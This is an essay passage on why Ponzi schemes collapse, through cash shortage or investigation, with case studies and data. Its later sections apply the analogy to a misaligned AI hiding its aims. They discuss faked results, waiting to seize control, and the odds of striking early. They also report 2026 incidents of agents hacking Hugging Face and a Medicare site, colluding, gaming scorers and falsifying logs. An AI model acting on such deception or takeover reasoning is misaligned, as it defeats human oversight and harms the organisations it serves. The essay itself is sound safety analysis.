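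The SEC most likely began investigating in June or earlier, but it has not published the date. It sued on July 10, alleging that nine days after its staff interviewed Frost, he withdrew $100,000 from company accounts and wrote $210,875 in checks to a gold coin dealer. The interview must have taken place by July 1, at most four days after payments stopped. The SEC had also worked out the company's cash and yearly deficits through May 30. Its staff could hardly have requested, received and analyzed the bank records in the thirteen days between the halt and the lawsuit.

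It is therefore unclear whether First Liberty stopped because it ran out of money or because of the inquiry. Schemes that run out of cash usually begin by paying late, as PCI and Olint did, but First Liberty seems to have paid everyone on time until it stopped all payments. That would make sense if its owner or lawyers realized that taking more deposits with the SEC watching would make matters worse. Frost may also have gone to the authorities himself when he saw how little money was left. His quick agreement to the SEC's demands is consistent with either explanation.

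The company's cash was falling quickly in any case. Hays, who took over on July 11, first reported more than $1.6 million in its bank accounts, but the later *Second Quarterly Report of Receiver* (Hays, 2026) put the balance at about $888,000. Depending on which figure is correct, between 40 percent and two-thirds of the May 30 balance had gone in six weeks, even though interest payments stopped during the fourth week.

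The inquiry may well have determined which week First Liberty closed. But the company would probably have failed by the end of 2025 without an inquiry, unless its advertising had started to bring in much more money. The lack of cash was probably the more important cause, though this is less certain than in any of the 2008 cases. The two causes may also have been connected, because a company short of cash has to advertise for more investors, and the SEC is more likely to notice an unregistered investment advertised on national radio than one sold among friends.

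### A shortage without a crisis

No bank panic or market crash preceded the halt, and nobody has reported a rush of redemptions. First Liberty had run a deficit every year since 2021, and its remaining cash would have covered a few months of interest. A scheme can evidently nearly run out of money in ordinary times, as we would expect from the arithmetic of collapse.

The wider economy may still have played some part. The 2020 recession probably weakened some of the businesses that First Liberty had lent to in 2019. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, which would have made it harder for borrowers to refinance their bridge loans. But by then the company was already paying old investors with new money, so higher rates could have sped up its decline but not started it. The defaults of individual borrowers, and Frost's decision to hide them, seem enough to explain the rest.

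First Liberty's investors had little left to recover. At the end of 2025, Hays held about $3.6 million, less than 5 percent of their losses. Two-thirds of that money came from one borrower, who disputed how much more he owed. Investors could begin filing claims only after a court order of October 27, 2026, according to *First Liberty Ponzi Victims Can Now File Claims to Recover Lost Money* (White-Stevens, 2026).

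### Three other endings

J&J Purchasing, in Las Vegas, was still paying its investors when FBI agents went to question the lawyer Matthew Beasley at his house on March 3, 2022. According to the FBI, Beasley drew a gun, an agent shot him, and during the standoff that followed he admitted to running a Ponzi scheme. In a complaint filed that April, the SEC alleged that Beasley and his partner Jeffrey Judd had raised about $449 million since 2017. Investors thought they were lending to people who had settled injury claims and were waiting for their money, and expected returns of about 12.5 percent every three months.

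EminiFX, a New York company, claimed to trade crypto assets and foreign currencies and promised at least 5 percent a week. Its founder, Eddy Alexandre, took in more than $248 million in about eight months, according to the Justice Department. Federal agents arrested him in May 2022. He pleaded guilty the following February and received nine years in prison. The company had not run out of money, and a receiver later recovered well over $100 million for its investors.

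NovaTech, another crypto scheme, collapsed in 2023 when it could no longer pay, and most of its customers could not withdraw their money. The SEC alleged in August 2024 that Cynthia and Eddy Petion had raised more than $650 million from over 200,000 people since 2019, and had used most of it to pay earlier investors and recruiters. NovaTech is weaker evidence than First Liberty that a scheme can fail in calm conditions. Crypto prices had fallen sharply in 2022 and the exchange FTX had failed that November, so NovaTech's customers may have wanted their money back for the same reasons that Madoff's did in 2008.

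The table compares the four cases. They were chosen to illustrate different endings, so the table does not show how common each ending is.

| Scheme | Start | Size | Trigger | Exposing act | Legal end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Liberty | Investments sold from about 2014; Ponzi payments by 2021 | $140 million raised (SEC allegation); $76 million lost (court finding) | Probably lack of cash after loan defaults; federal inquiry may have set the date | SEC lawsuit, July 10, 2025, after the halt of June 27 | Asset freeze and receiver, July 11, 2025 |
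| J&J Purchasing | 2017 (SEC allegation) | $449 million raised (SEC allegation) | FBI investigation | Beasley's confession, March 3, 2022 | SEC lawsuit, April 2022 |
| EminiFX | September 2021 | $248 million raised (guilty plea) | Federal investigation | Alexandre's arrest, May 2022 | Arrest and asset freeze, May 2022 |
| NovaTech | 2019 (SEC allegation) | $650 million raised (SEC allegation) | Probably lack of cash, after a fall in crypto prices | Customers' failure to get their money out, 2023 | SEC lawsuit, August 2024 |

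Investigators reached J&J and EminiFX before the money ran out, but neither scheme could have lasted much longer. Artzrouni's rule requires deposits to grow in pace with promised returns. For J&J, that meant growth of about 60 percent a year, which it had apparently managed for five years. For EminiFX, it meant more than twelvefold growth in a year. Alexandre's arrest probably brought EminiFX's end forward by months, but more than $100 million was still there to return.

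## What counts of hundreds of schemes show

Most Ponzi schemes are much smaller and shorter-lived than Madoff's or Stanford's. Among the 376 that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012, the median scheme raised $14.7 million from 150 investors and lasted 3.1 years, according to Deason and colleagues. The mean duration was 4.3 years, because a minority lasted far longer than the rest.

If a scheme has the same chance of ending every year, a mean life of 4.3 years implies an annual chance of about one in five from all causes. These schemes' average chance of being detected in a given year was therefore probably no higher than 20 percent, and much lower if many of them ran out of money first.

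Other collections show similar patterns. Marquet International, an investigations firm, examined 329 US schemes of more than $1 million that came to light between 2002 and 2011. They lasted 5.3 years on average, and their median size was $20 million. Barlevy and Xavier cite a larger dataset by Marie Springer, which covers 1,359 schemes between 1960 and 2022.

### Why the counts differ

Counts for 2009, the worst year on record, range from fewer than 60 schemes to more than 150. The highest comes from an Associated Press story that the Jamaica Observer printed that December. AP reporters reviewed criminal cases at the FBI and every US attorney's office, and actions by state prosecutors and state and federal regulators. They included schemes of only a few hundred thousand dollars.

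Ponzitracker's *Ten Years After Madoff, Updated Ponzi Database Shows Schemes Are Thriving* gives 118 for the same year. It draws on news reports and generally leaves out schemes below about $1 million. Austin, in *What Effect Has the SEC’s Whistleblower Award Program had on Ponzi Schemes*, counted only schemes that the SEC acted against, and found 58 in the year from August 2008 and 57 in the next.

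The table shows Austin's figures beside Ponzitracker's, including the website's later updates. Austin's years run from August 12 to the following August 11, so her entry for 2008 includes the first half of 2009.

| Year | US schemes discovered (Ponzitracker) | SEC actions in the year from August 12 (Austin) |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | – | 21 |
| 2005 | – | 26 |
| 2006 | – | 19 |
| 2007 | – | 30 |
| 2008 | 40 | 58 |
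| 2009 | 118 | 57 |
| 2010 | 80 | 32 |
| 2011 | 99 | 32 |
| 2012 | 103 | 33 |
| 2013 | 65 | 28 |
| 2014 | 66 | 30 |
| 2015 | 73 | 33 |
| 2016 | 65 | 28 |
| 2017 | 60 | 34 |
| 2018 | 42 | 38 |
| 2019 | 60 | 44 |
| 2020 | 46 | 35 |
| 2021 | 34 | – |
| 2022 | 58 | – |
| 2023 | 66 | – |

The wider counts also show a bigger jump. The Associated Press found nearly four times as many schemes in 2009 as in 2008, and Ponzitracker found three times as many, but SEC actions only about doubled. Criminal prosecutors and state regulators may have increased their caseloads more than the SEC did. Newspapers also took more interest in Ponzi schemes after Madoff's arrest, which would have made small ones easier to find in 2009.

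The counts also differ in how they define and date schemes. Deason and colleagues searched the SEC's website for the words "ponzi scheme" or "pyramid scheme", so they missed frauds that the agency described in other terms. Austin included any scheme that used investors' money to pay existing investors, whatever the SEC called it. The Associated Press (AP) counted a scheme when prosecutors or regulators filed a case, which can be months after the money ran out. For example, Stanford's bank was short of cash from October 2008 but appears in the AP's tally for 2009.

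The latest annual figure is 66 schemes, which Maglich (2024) counted for Ponzitracker in *Ponzi Schemes Hit 7-Year High In 2023*. That is little more than half the count for 2009, although the National Law Review cited it as a sign that Ponzi schemes were near "all-time highs". Phelps (2025) reported at least 13 new schemes in a single month in *October 2025 Ponzi Scheme Roundup*. Her monthly counts may include smaller schemes than Ponzitracker's, so multiplying them by twelve would not give a comparable annual figure.

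### Share prices and the number of cases

Deason and colleagues compared the number of SEC cases in each quarter with the S&P 500's return in the same quarter and found a correlation of −0.284. The SEC tended to sue more schemes in quarters when share prices did badly. Squaring the correlation shows that the quarterly return accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in the number of cases.

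If the 99 quarters in the sample were independent, a correlation this strong would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. But the cases came in clusters. The SEC brought ten or more in only four quarters, all in 2008 or 2009, so the result may depend heavily on a single crisis.

The figure could also understate the link between downturns and collapses. The number of cases peaked at 20 in the last quarter of 2009, when share prices had been recovering since March. That peak counts as evidence against a link in a same-quarter comparison, although an operator whose investors began withdrawing in late 2008 could easily have taken a year to fail and reach court. The number of cases also grew over time for reasons that had little to do with the market, and only 11 of the 376 date from before 1993. Comparing cases with returns from several quarters earlier, and allowing for this growth,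 would better show how much downturns matter.

Even a strong correlation would not explain why schemes fail in downturns, since redemptions and policing both tend to increase at such times.

### More redemptions or more policing

Ponzitracker gives two reasons for the surge. Market losses and the news about Madoff led nervous investors to withdraw from other funds, and schemes that could not find new money collapsed. Regulators, under criticism for missing Madoff, also became more aggressive. These causes are hard to separate, partly because the exposure of one large scheme can lead investors to withdraw from many others.

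The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had already combined the two explanations in *The Great Crash, 1929* (1955), though he was writing about employees who steal from their employers. He called the amount of undiscovered embezzlement at any moment "the bezzle". In a boom, he argued, people are trusting and money is plentiful, so theft increases and fewer thieves get caught. In a slump, employers become suspicious and order audits. The crash of 1929 also ruined employees who had stolen money to bet on shares. They could no longer hope to put it back, and some confessed. Galbraith thought this last effect was the most important, but he gave examples rather than counts.

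A third possible reason for the surge, from his account, is that a long boom leaves more fraud to discover. The S&P 500 roughly doubled between October 2002 and October 2007, and according to Ponzitracker, very few Ponzi schemes came to light in those years, so many more than usual may have been running when the crisis began.

A single year of heavy redemptions should produce a surge of collapses followed by several unusually quiet years. Suppose that 200 schemes are running, 40 start each year, and a fifth of those running end each year. Then 40 end in a normal year, which is what Ponzitracker counted in 2008. If a crisis ends 60 percent of the 200 in one year, 120 collapse, about as many as in 2009. That leaves 120 schemes, including the year's 40 new ones, and only 24 of them would end in the next year at the normal rate.

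Ponzitracker's count of schemes rose from 80 in 2010 to 99 in 2011 and 103 in 2012. Slow prosecutions may account for some of these cases, because the SEC's caseload had fallen back to 32 by the year starting in August 2010. Tougher policing probably accounts for some of the rest.

Tougher policing cannot permanently raise the number of schemes caught each year just by catching them sooner, because in the long run schemes cannot end faster than they start. The SEC acted against an average of 24 schemes a year in the four years before the crisis and 33.5 a year in the decade from August 2011. Either more people were starting Ponzi schemes, or the SEC was suing over schemes that it would once have ignored or left to other agencies. If the SEC was suing over more of them, some of the extra policing would have added lawsuits without ending any scheme earlier.

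Redemptions seem to explain more of the 2009 rise in failed schemes than investigation does. The Associated Press reported that the FBI had 651 agents working on high-yield investment fraud that year, up from 429 in 2008. The SEC opened about 6 percent more investigations and obtained 82 percent more restraining orders in Ponzi and other securities fraud cases. These increases are much smaller than the three- or fourfold rise in failed schemes, and some of the extra work was a response to schemes that had already collapsed. Lanny Breuer, who ran the Justice Department's criminal division and could have credited its investigators, said the "financial meltdown" had exposed frauds that might otherwise have gone undetected for longer.

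The SEC had also begun to focus more on Ponzi schemes well before the surge. They made up 9 percent of its enforcement workload in 2005, 17 percent in 2008 and 21 percent in 2009, so most of the increase had happened by 2008.

### The pandemic and the counts since 2018

The pandemic hurt the economy and hindered investigators at the same time, so the number of schemes discovered in 2020 should have risen if redemptions mattered most and fallen if investigations did. It fell from 60 in 2019 to 46 in 2020 and 34 in 2021, according to Ponzitracker's *2021 Ponzi Schemes* (2022). Ponzitracker's *Ponzi Scheme Discoveries Skyrocketed In 2022* attributes the fall partly to delayed investigations.

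This is some evidence that the counts depend on policing, but the recession was unusual. Share prices recovered within months and governments sent money to many households, so investors may have had less need to redeem than in 2008. Austin's figures also fit the policing explanation less well, since the SEC acted against 44 schemes in the year to August 2020, its highest number since the financial crisis.

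Discoveries of Ponzi schemes rebounded in 2022, when investigators were back at work. But cryptocurrency prices were also falling, and more than a quarter of that year's schemes had a significant connection to crypto, so it is hard to tell how much of the rebound came from renewed investigation and how much from falling prices.

The years before the pandemic are just as ambiguous. Ponzitracker's count fell to 42 in 2018, near the end of a long rise in share prices, even though the SEC was by then examining 17 percent of investment advisers a year, up from 10 percent. This suggests that schemes survived because investors were content to leave their money in. But the count rose to 60 in 2019 without a recession, which suggests that enforcement also matters.

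### Records that would settle the question

Neither Deason and colleagues nor Austin recorded how each scheme came to light. Deason and colleagues noted whether an operator had held seminars and whether he was an immigrant, but not whether he had started paying late or who had reported him. Dyck, Morse and Zingales recorded who revealed each fraud, but they studied large public companies.

A useful dataset would give three facts about each scheme:

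- the date of its first late or missed payment
- the date an investigator first opened an inquiry
- the cash it held when it stopped, compared with the redemptions that were due

A scheme that paid late before anyone looked into it, and had almost no money left, probably failed for lack of cash. EminiFX clearly didn't fail that way, because it still had more than $100 million when agents arrested its founder. If redemptions caused the surge of 2009, schemes with late payments and empty accounts should make up a larger share of that year's cases than of earlier ones. If policing caused it, investigators should have stopped more schemes that could still pay. Receivers often report how much cash they found, so researchers could probably collect some of this evidence for hundreds of schemes.

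Frauds that are not vulnerable to redemptions would provide another test. Tougher policing should expose more insider traders, but a liquidity shock should not, because they owe no investors their money back. The FBI opened about 20 percent more securities fraud investigations of all kinds in 2009 than in 2008, a small increase compared with the rise in failed Ponzi schemes. However, the FBI may have directed most of its extra effort at Ponzi schemes.

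### Paying people to report fraud

In August 2011 the SEC began offering rewards to whistleblowers, partly because it had failed to act on warnings about Madoff. Someone whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money. By 2021 the agency had paid more than $560 million to 106 people.

Austin compared the seven years before the program with the ten years after it. She expected rewards to bring in earlier tips, so the SEC would stop schemes sooner. But the typical scheme lasted slightly longer over time, and the number of cases each year stayed about the same apart from the surge during the crisis. The median amount raised and the median number of victims did fall.

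Smaller schemes would be a good sign if the SEC were catching them before they could grow, but then they should also have been younger. The SEC may instead have been taking on more small cases, and Austin adds that publicity about Madoff may have made investors more cautious. Her comparison has no control group, so it cannot show what would have happened without the rewards.

The SEC does not seem to lack tips. It received 6,911 in 2020, and about 1,100 of them concerned "offering fraud", a category that seems to include Ponzi schemes. But it acted against only a few dozen Ponzi schemes a year. Austin suggests that many tips may concern the same scheme or be too vague to use, and that the SEC may have too little money or other priorities. To protect whistleblowers from retaliation, the agency does not disclose which cases began with a tip, so outsiders cannot tell how many schemes tips exposed.

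The case for rewards may also be weaker for Ponzi schemes than for corporate fraud. When the SEC proposed the program, it cited Dyck and colleagues' finding that employees revealed 41 percent of frauds in health care, where they can often claim a reward, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Large companies have many employees who might notice something wrong. In 57 percent of Deason and colleagues' cases, the operator worked alone, so there may have been no insider like Deanna Coleman to go to the authorities.

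### What helps a scheme last

Deason and colleagues also estimated which features are associated with schemes that last longer. The table converts their results into percentages, showing each feature's effect with the others held constant.

| Feature of the scheme | Difference in how long it lasted |
|---|---|
| Each social tie to victims, such as family, religion or ethnicity | About 20% longer |
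| Targets elderly people | About 35% longer |
| Advertises in the mass media | About 40% shorter |
| Operator has an earlier conviction for financial fraud | About 27% shorter |
| Pays recruiters or rewards referrals | No clear difference |

Schemes that paid recruiters did raise about 60 percent more money, but they did not last longer, perhaps because the commissions used up cash.

Each of these results could reflect either redemptions or detection. People who trust the operator may be slower both to ask for their money and to complain. Maglich quotes a newspaper report that victims of frauds within close-knit communities can be hard to persuade to cooperate with the authorities. Advertising makes a scheme easier for regulators to notice, but it also attracts strangers, who may lose confidence sooner. All the features together account for only about 13 percent of the variation in how long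 schemes last.

Fake audits also seem to help. *The role of accounting in Ponzi schemes* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2021) examines how operators use false accounts to gain trust. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, regulators were about 40 percent less likely to detect schemes that used falsified audit reports. If the researchers again treated the SEC's first court filing as the end of a scheme, this result may have less to do with regulators than it appears. A fake audit that persuaded investors to leave their money in would delay the collapse, and therefore the lawsuit, even if no regulator read it.

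### Schemes missing from the counts

A sample of SEC lawsuits includes only schemes that ended up in court, whatever brought them down, so it cannot show how often the SEC ends Ponzi schemes. It also leaves out many known schemes. Deason and colleagues compared their sample with 24 cases in a legal reference book and found 11 missing. The SEC had not used the term "Ponzi scheme" in seven of them, and the other four did not appear on its website.

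States with an SEC office also had three to five times as many prosecuted schemes as otherwise similar states, although the researchers had thought that an office might deter fraud. Financial centers, where the SEC puts its offices, may attract more fraudsters, but schemes far from an office may also be more likely to escape a lawsuit.

Schemes missing from the counts could bias the results in either direction. If an operator runs out of money and convinces his investors that an honest business failed, his fraud would never enter the records as a Ponzi scheme, so the counts would miss a scheme ended by a cash shortage. State regulators probably stop some small schemes in their first months, and a count of SEC cases would miss those detections. A few operators may have earned back their losses and repaid everyone.

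Famous cases have a more predictable bias, because a scheme usually has to escape detection for years to become large enough to be famous. Suppose investigators catch 20 percent of the remaining schemes each year and none runs out of cash. After 20 years, just over 1 percent would still be running. Anyone who studied only those would find two decades of missed opportunities in every case and might conclude that investigators rarely succeed, even though they had caught almost 99 percent of the schemes.

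Some schemes may last very long partly by luck. In Marquet International's sample, 11 of the 329 schemes lasted more than 20 years, according to Diligentia Group, another investigations firm. If all 329 had faced the same constant chance of ending, with an average life of 5.3 years, about eight would have lasted that long. Madoff and Stanford also had advantages, including Madoff's respectable brokerage and Stanford's bribed regulator. The SEC's long failure to stop them is weak evidence of how often investigators catch a $15 million scheme in its second or third year.

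## What the pattern implies for an AI that hides its aims

A misaligned AI that hides its aims would resemble a Ponzi operator in at least one way. It would need people to keep trusting it, because they control the computers it runs on. Madoff and Petters ran short of cash when no investigator was close to catching them. A setback in funding or trust might similarly expose an AI that nobody suspects. This hopeful argument is an inference from the fraud cases, and it has five steps:

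1. Until a misaligned AI can manage without people, it depends on them for computing power, money and access to other systems.
2. People provide these only while they trust the AI and think it is worth the cost.
3. To keep their trust, the AI must hide the difference between what they believe about it and the truth, which gets harder as they use it for more.
4. Sooner or later their support falls short, perhaps because investors pull out or a product fails.
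5. The AI can then no longer keep up the deception, and people learn of its aims without having looked for them.

It seems plausible that an AI that hides its aims would depend on people and that their support would sometimes falter. It is less clear that its aims would get harder to hide, or that losing support would reveal them. A Ponzi scheme is fragile because its hidden debt grows, its investors can demand payment, and it needs new money to pay them. A deceptive AI might not have all three weaknesses.

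### What an AI could owe

Suppose a battery company uses an AI to develop new materials. The AI reports that a sample survived 1,000 charging cycles, but it never ran the test. The hidden shortfall is the difference between the results the company thinks it has and the results it actually has.

For an AI, the equivalent of a redemption is someone using its result in a way that works only if the result is true, such as building a battery with a material it reported. Reading the AI's report does not count, just as Madoff's clients did not test him by reading their statements.

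An equivalent of the inflow is harder to find. A Ponzi operator can pay any redemption with any deposit, but more computing power does not make a false test result true. It would help the AI only if the AI used it to run the missing test before anyone checked, or to invent more data that fit the first lie. People who trust the AI check less of its work, so trust is more like a drop in redemptions than a new deposit.

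The shock could be a sudden increase in checking. If one battery caught fire, the company might retest everything the AI had reported, much as Sude's default made Albanians doubt the other companies. But the retesting would probably develop more slowly than a run on a fund, because an engineer can wait a month and still repeat a test.

The shock could also be a loss of money or computing power, but the comparison is weaker in that case. Investors who abandon a Ponzi scheme ask for their balances, which exposes the shortfall. But if a company abandons a research project, it may never build the battery, so nobody finds out that the test result was false.

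### An AI with debts and an AI without

If two later studies rely on the false result from the battery company's AI, the AI may have to fake those as well so that they agree with the first. If two more studies rely on each of those, and so on, one false result becomes 63 after five rounds. Engineers who try to use any of them could discover the problem. The number of false results grows only if people build on them, so a result that nobody uses could go decades without causing the AI any trouble.

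Now suppose a second company's AI runs every test honestly, and the company's batteries work. The AI plans to seize control of the company's computers once it is confident that nobody can stop it. Until then it does good work, because that earns it more access.

The second company could recheck everything its AI has ever done and find nothing wrong. It would probably trust the AI more afterwards, as many investors trusted Madoff more after he repaid them in 1992. The company is mistaken about what the AI will do later, but no customer or engineer can make the AI show that behavior today. The secret doesn't necessarily get harder to keep, because the AI could have the same plan in its fifth year as in its first, though it could do more damage by then.

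| | Ponzi operator | AI that fakes results | AI that works honestly but hides its aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden debt | Balances with no money behind them | False results that later work relies on | None |
| Redemption | An investor withdraws money | Someone uses or repeats a result | None that would reveal the aims |
| Inflow | New deposits | Time and computing power to cover up | Access and computing power for later use |
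| Likely effect of losing support | Cannot pay, so the fraud comes out | Exposed if people check, hidden if they drop the work | Loses the means to act, but its aims stay unknown |

Losing support might still stop the second AI. If the company shut it down to save money, the AI could not carry out its plan. But the company would not know what it had avoided, and might train a replacement the same way and give it the same aims.

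Real systems might not fit either category. An AI with hidden aims might do most of its work well but sabotage research that could expose it, leaving a gap between the work it appeared to do and the work it did, which someone could discover. It would also have to give false answers when people asked about its aims, and those answers might contradict each other. But someone would have to compare the answers to notice, so the contradictions would be exposed by an investigation rather than a run.

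The hopeful argument therefore applies fairly well to an AI that fakes results, but poorly to one that does good work while it waits. The second kind is probably more dangerous, because people would have good reasons to keep giving it more access.

### Who noticed in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 provide limited evidence of how AI misbehavior comes to light. In these incidents, agents (AI systems that use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks on their own) broke rules to complete their assigned tasks. Most of the incidents lasted hours or days, and none was a long concealment like Madoff's.

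In July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The independent evaluator METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored so they could fool the scorer. Some also worked on falsifying the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records it evaluated.

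Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing whose AI was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

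OpenAI made the connection on July 20, according to its August technical report. The day before, an alert had drawn its attention to agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, separately from the Hugging Face attack. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an intruder had taken them.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but the staff on call decided the test could continue.

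On July 4, the agents overloaded and crashed the server that carried their messages. Investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The repairs wiped the message board, but the leaders of the response did not realize how significant the agents' communication was. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents had a new message board by the next day.

The crash is the part of these incidents that most resembles a liquidity shock. The agents' activity outgrew the server it depended on, and the crash led people to investigate. They found only part of the problem, much as the SEC's 1992 lawsuit stopped Madoff's feeder without exposing Madoff.

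On June 19 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review covering billions of past agent runs. The timing suggests the Hugging Face incident prompted the review.

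OpenAI did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10, 83 days after the breach. Staff saw the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. The government now plans to create a regulator that could penalize AI companies that don't report such incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

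The AI developer Anthropic found four cases by searching old records. It began looking after OpenAI's disclosure, according to McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. In July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own testing of an Anthropic model.

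The first search missed some records. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Each run had lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The models had not tried to conceal what they did, and Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehavior this severe in its tests before release.

Anthropic also changed its mind about why the models had attacked real targets. In July it said the reason seemed to be that they believed the internet was simulated, as they had written in their reasoning. By September it regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed." It had shown separate copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, the same evidence without the earlier context, and they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now thinks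 the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The SEC had made a similar mistake when it relied on trading records that came from Madoff.

| Incident | How it came to light | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | The victim's monitoring, then an alert at OpenAI | Days |
| Medicare breach | OpenAI's review of past runs | Up to eight weeks |
| Anthropic's four cases | Searches of old records | Up to about seven months |

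Outsiders have since found signs that some of this activity went on for longer, unnoticed for months, though each episode may have been short. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) uses public records from a web-security service to trace apparent agent activity back to at least March 6. It links some of the later activity to OpenAI's agents and reports weaker evidence of similar behavior in November 2025. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) describes an investigation that the security firm Asymmetric began after news of the Australian breach. Within days, the firm found that agents had taken data, most of it public, from 55 websites between March and September.

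In most of these cases, people found the misbehavior by monitoring or searching for it. Several searches began only after another incident became public, just as Madoff's arrest revived the Stanford case. Companies also did not always tell the public what their staff knew. After an outside report exposed agents writing to several websites, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

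None of the incidents came to light because an AI lost funding. This is only weak evidence against the hopeful argument, since AI investment was growing rapidly and there was no funding shock to expose anything. Very few Ponzi schemes came to light during the boom before 2008 either.

We can also learn little from the incidents about an AI that works honestly while it waits. These agents left traces on other people's computers and in stored records. If an AI had not yet done anything wrong, there would be no break-in for a victim to notice, though its stored reasoning might still reveal its aims.

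### Acting early under stress

Stress might lead a misaligned AI to do something harmful before anyone discovers its aims. A Ponzi operator can choose to default while he still has cash, and an AI that expected to lose its computing power could also act while it still had some. Even Madoff, who stayed until the money was nearly gone, planned to send the last of it to people he favored.

The 2026 incidents somewhat support this objection, because agents took more risks when they were stuck. The test that led to the Hugging Face attack had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. As agents put more effort into reasoning, some tried increasingly risky strategies.

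Agents also took risks when they thought they had little to lose. Some believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer they should not have seen. METR found that these agents sometimes joined experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the other agents useful information.

However, these agents were trying to get a passing score or a piece of data, and the obstacle was usually a task they could not complete. An AI trying to avoid being shut down would be a very different case. The incidents show that difficulty can lead to escalation, but not how an AI with long-term plans would respond to a budget cut.

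The main reply to the objection is that an AI that acts early acts while it is weaker. Suppose an AI would have a 5 percent chance of seizing control if it tried today and a 50 percent chance if it waited three years. If it cares only about succeeding, it should wait if it has more than a 10 percent chance of lasting those three years without being caught or shut down. A mild downturn would not change its decision, though near-certain shutdown would.

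Forcing an AI that hides its aims to act now could make people safer. If it had a 20 percent chance of being caught each year, it would have about a 51 percent chance of lasting three years, and so about a 26 percent chance of eventually seizing control. A shock that made it try today would cut that to 5 percent. Early action would be worse for people only if the yearly chance of catching the AI was above about 54 percent, because then investigators would probably have caught it before it became dangerous.

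These numbers are invented, and the reply depends on the AI becoming much stronger with time. If its chance of success would rise only from 40 to 50 percent, it would act now unless it had at least an 80 percent chance of lasting three years. A downturn that slowed AI progress could therefore encourage early action both by making shutdown more likely and by reducing the gain from waiting. Similarly, the operator in Barlevy and Xavier's model defaults once deposits have stopped growing.

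A weaker AI could still do a lot of damage. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from running code on one part of the system to having administrator-level control across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. People may also be less able to respond during a crisis, especially if a company has just laid off its security staff.

A failed attempt would at least reveal that something was wrong. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". Stress would then have exposed the AI after all, but only through the harm that people wanted to prevent.

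The AI might also carry on as usual, as Madoff did for most of 2008. Waiting would be easier for an AI that did honest work, since it would have no redemptions to pay. This seems the most likely response to a mild setback.

### What a funding shock would change

AI companies depend on continued investment. Figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) imply that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026. Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more cash than their businesses brought in.

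Even a large shock might not leave AI systems short of computing power. If the four companies halved their spending in 2027, they would still spend up to $370 billion, not far below the 2025 total. The data centers they had already built could keep running. Selling shares in an AI company does not take away its computers the way withdrawing money from a Ponzi scheme drains its cash.

The effects on a particular company or model could be much larger. A developer that ran out of money might sell its computers or shut down its less profitable systems. It might discover that an AI had been deceptive if it tested the AI's past results before deciding whether to keep it, but a developer that looked only at cost might shut the AI down without finding out.

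OpenAI's response in July shows how a shutdown can help investigators. The company stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and kept copies of the model in restricted storage. Similarly, the court's freeze of Stanford's bank gave a receiver access to records that the SEC had never been able to get. But OpenAI already knew the model had misbehaved. A company that shut down a model only to save money would have less reason to keep it or study its records.

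A shortage of money could also make detection less likely, because a developer trying to survive might cut large reviews. Anthropic's large search used Claude to review 9.2 million records that an initial scan had flagged. METR estimated that its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free. The employers Galbraith described ordered more audits in a slump because they suspected theft, and a developer would need a similar reason to suspect its AI before it did the same.

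A loss of trust would be more likely than a loss of funding to expose an AI that fakes its results. News that one widely used AI had invented data would give customers a reason to recheck work they had already accepted, whereas a fall in AI companies' share prices would not.
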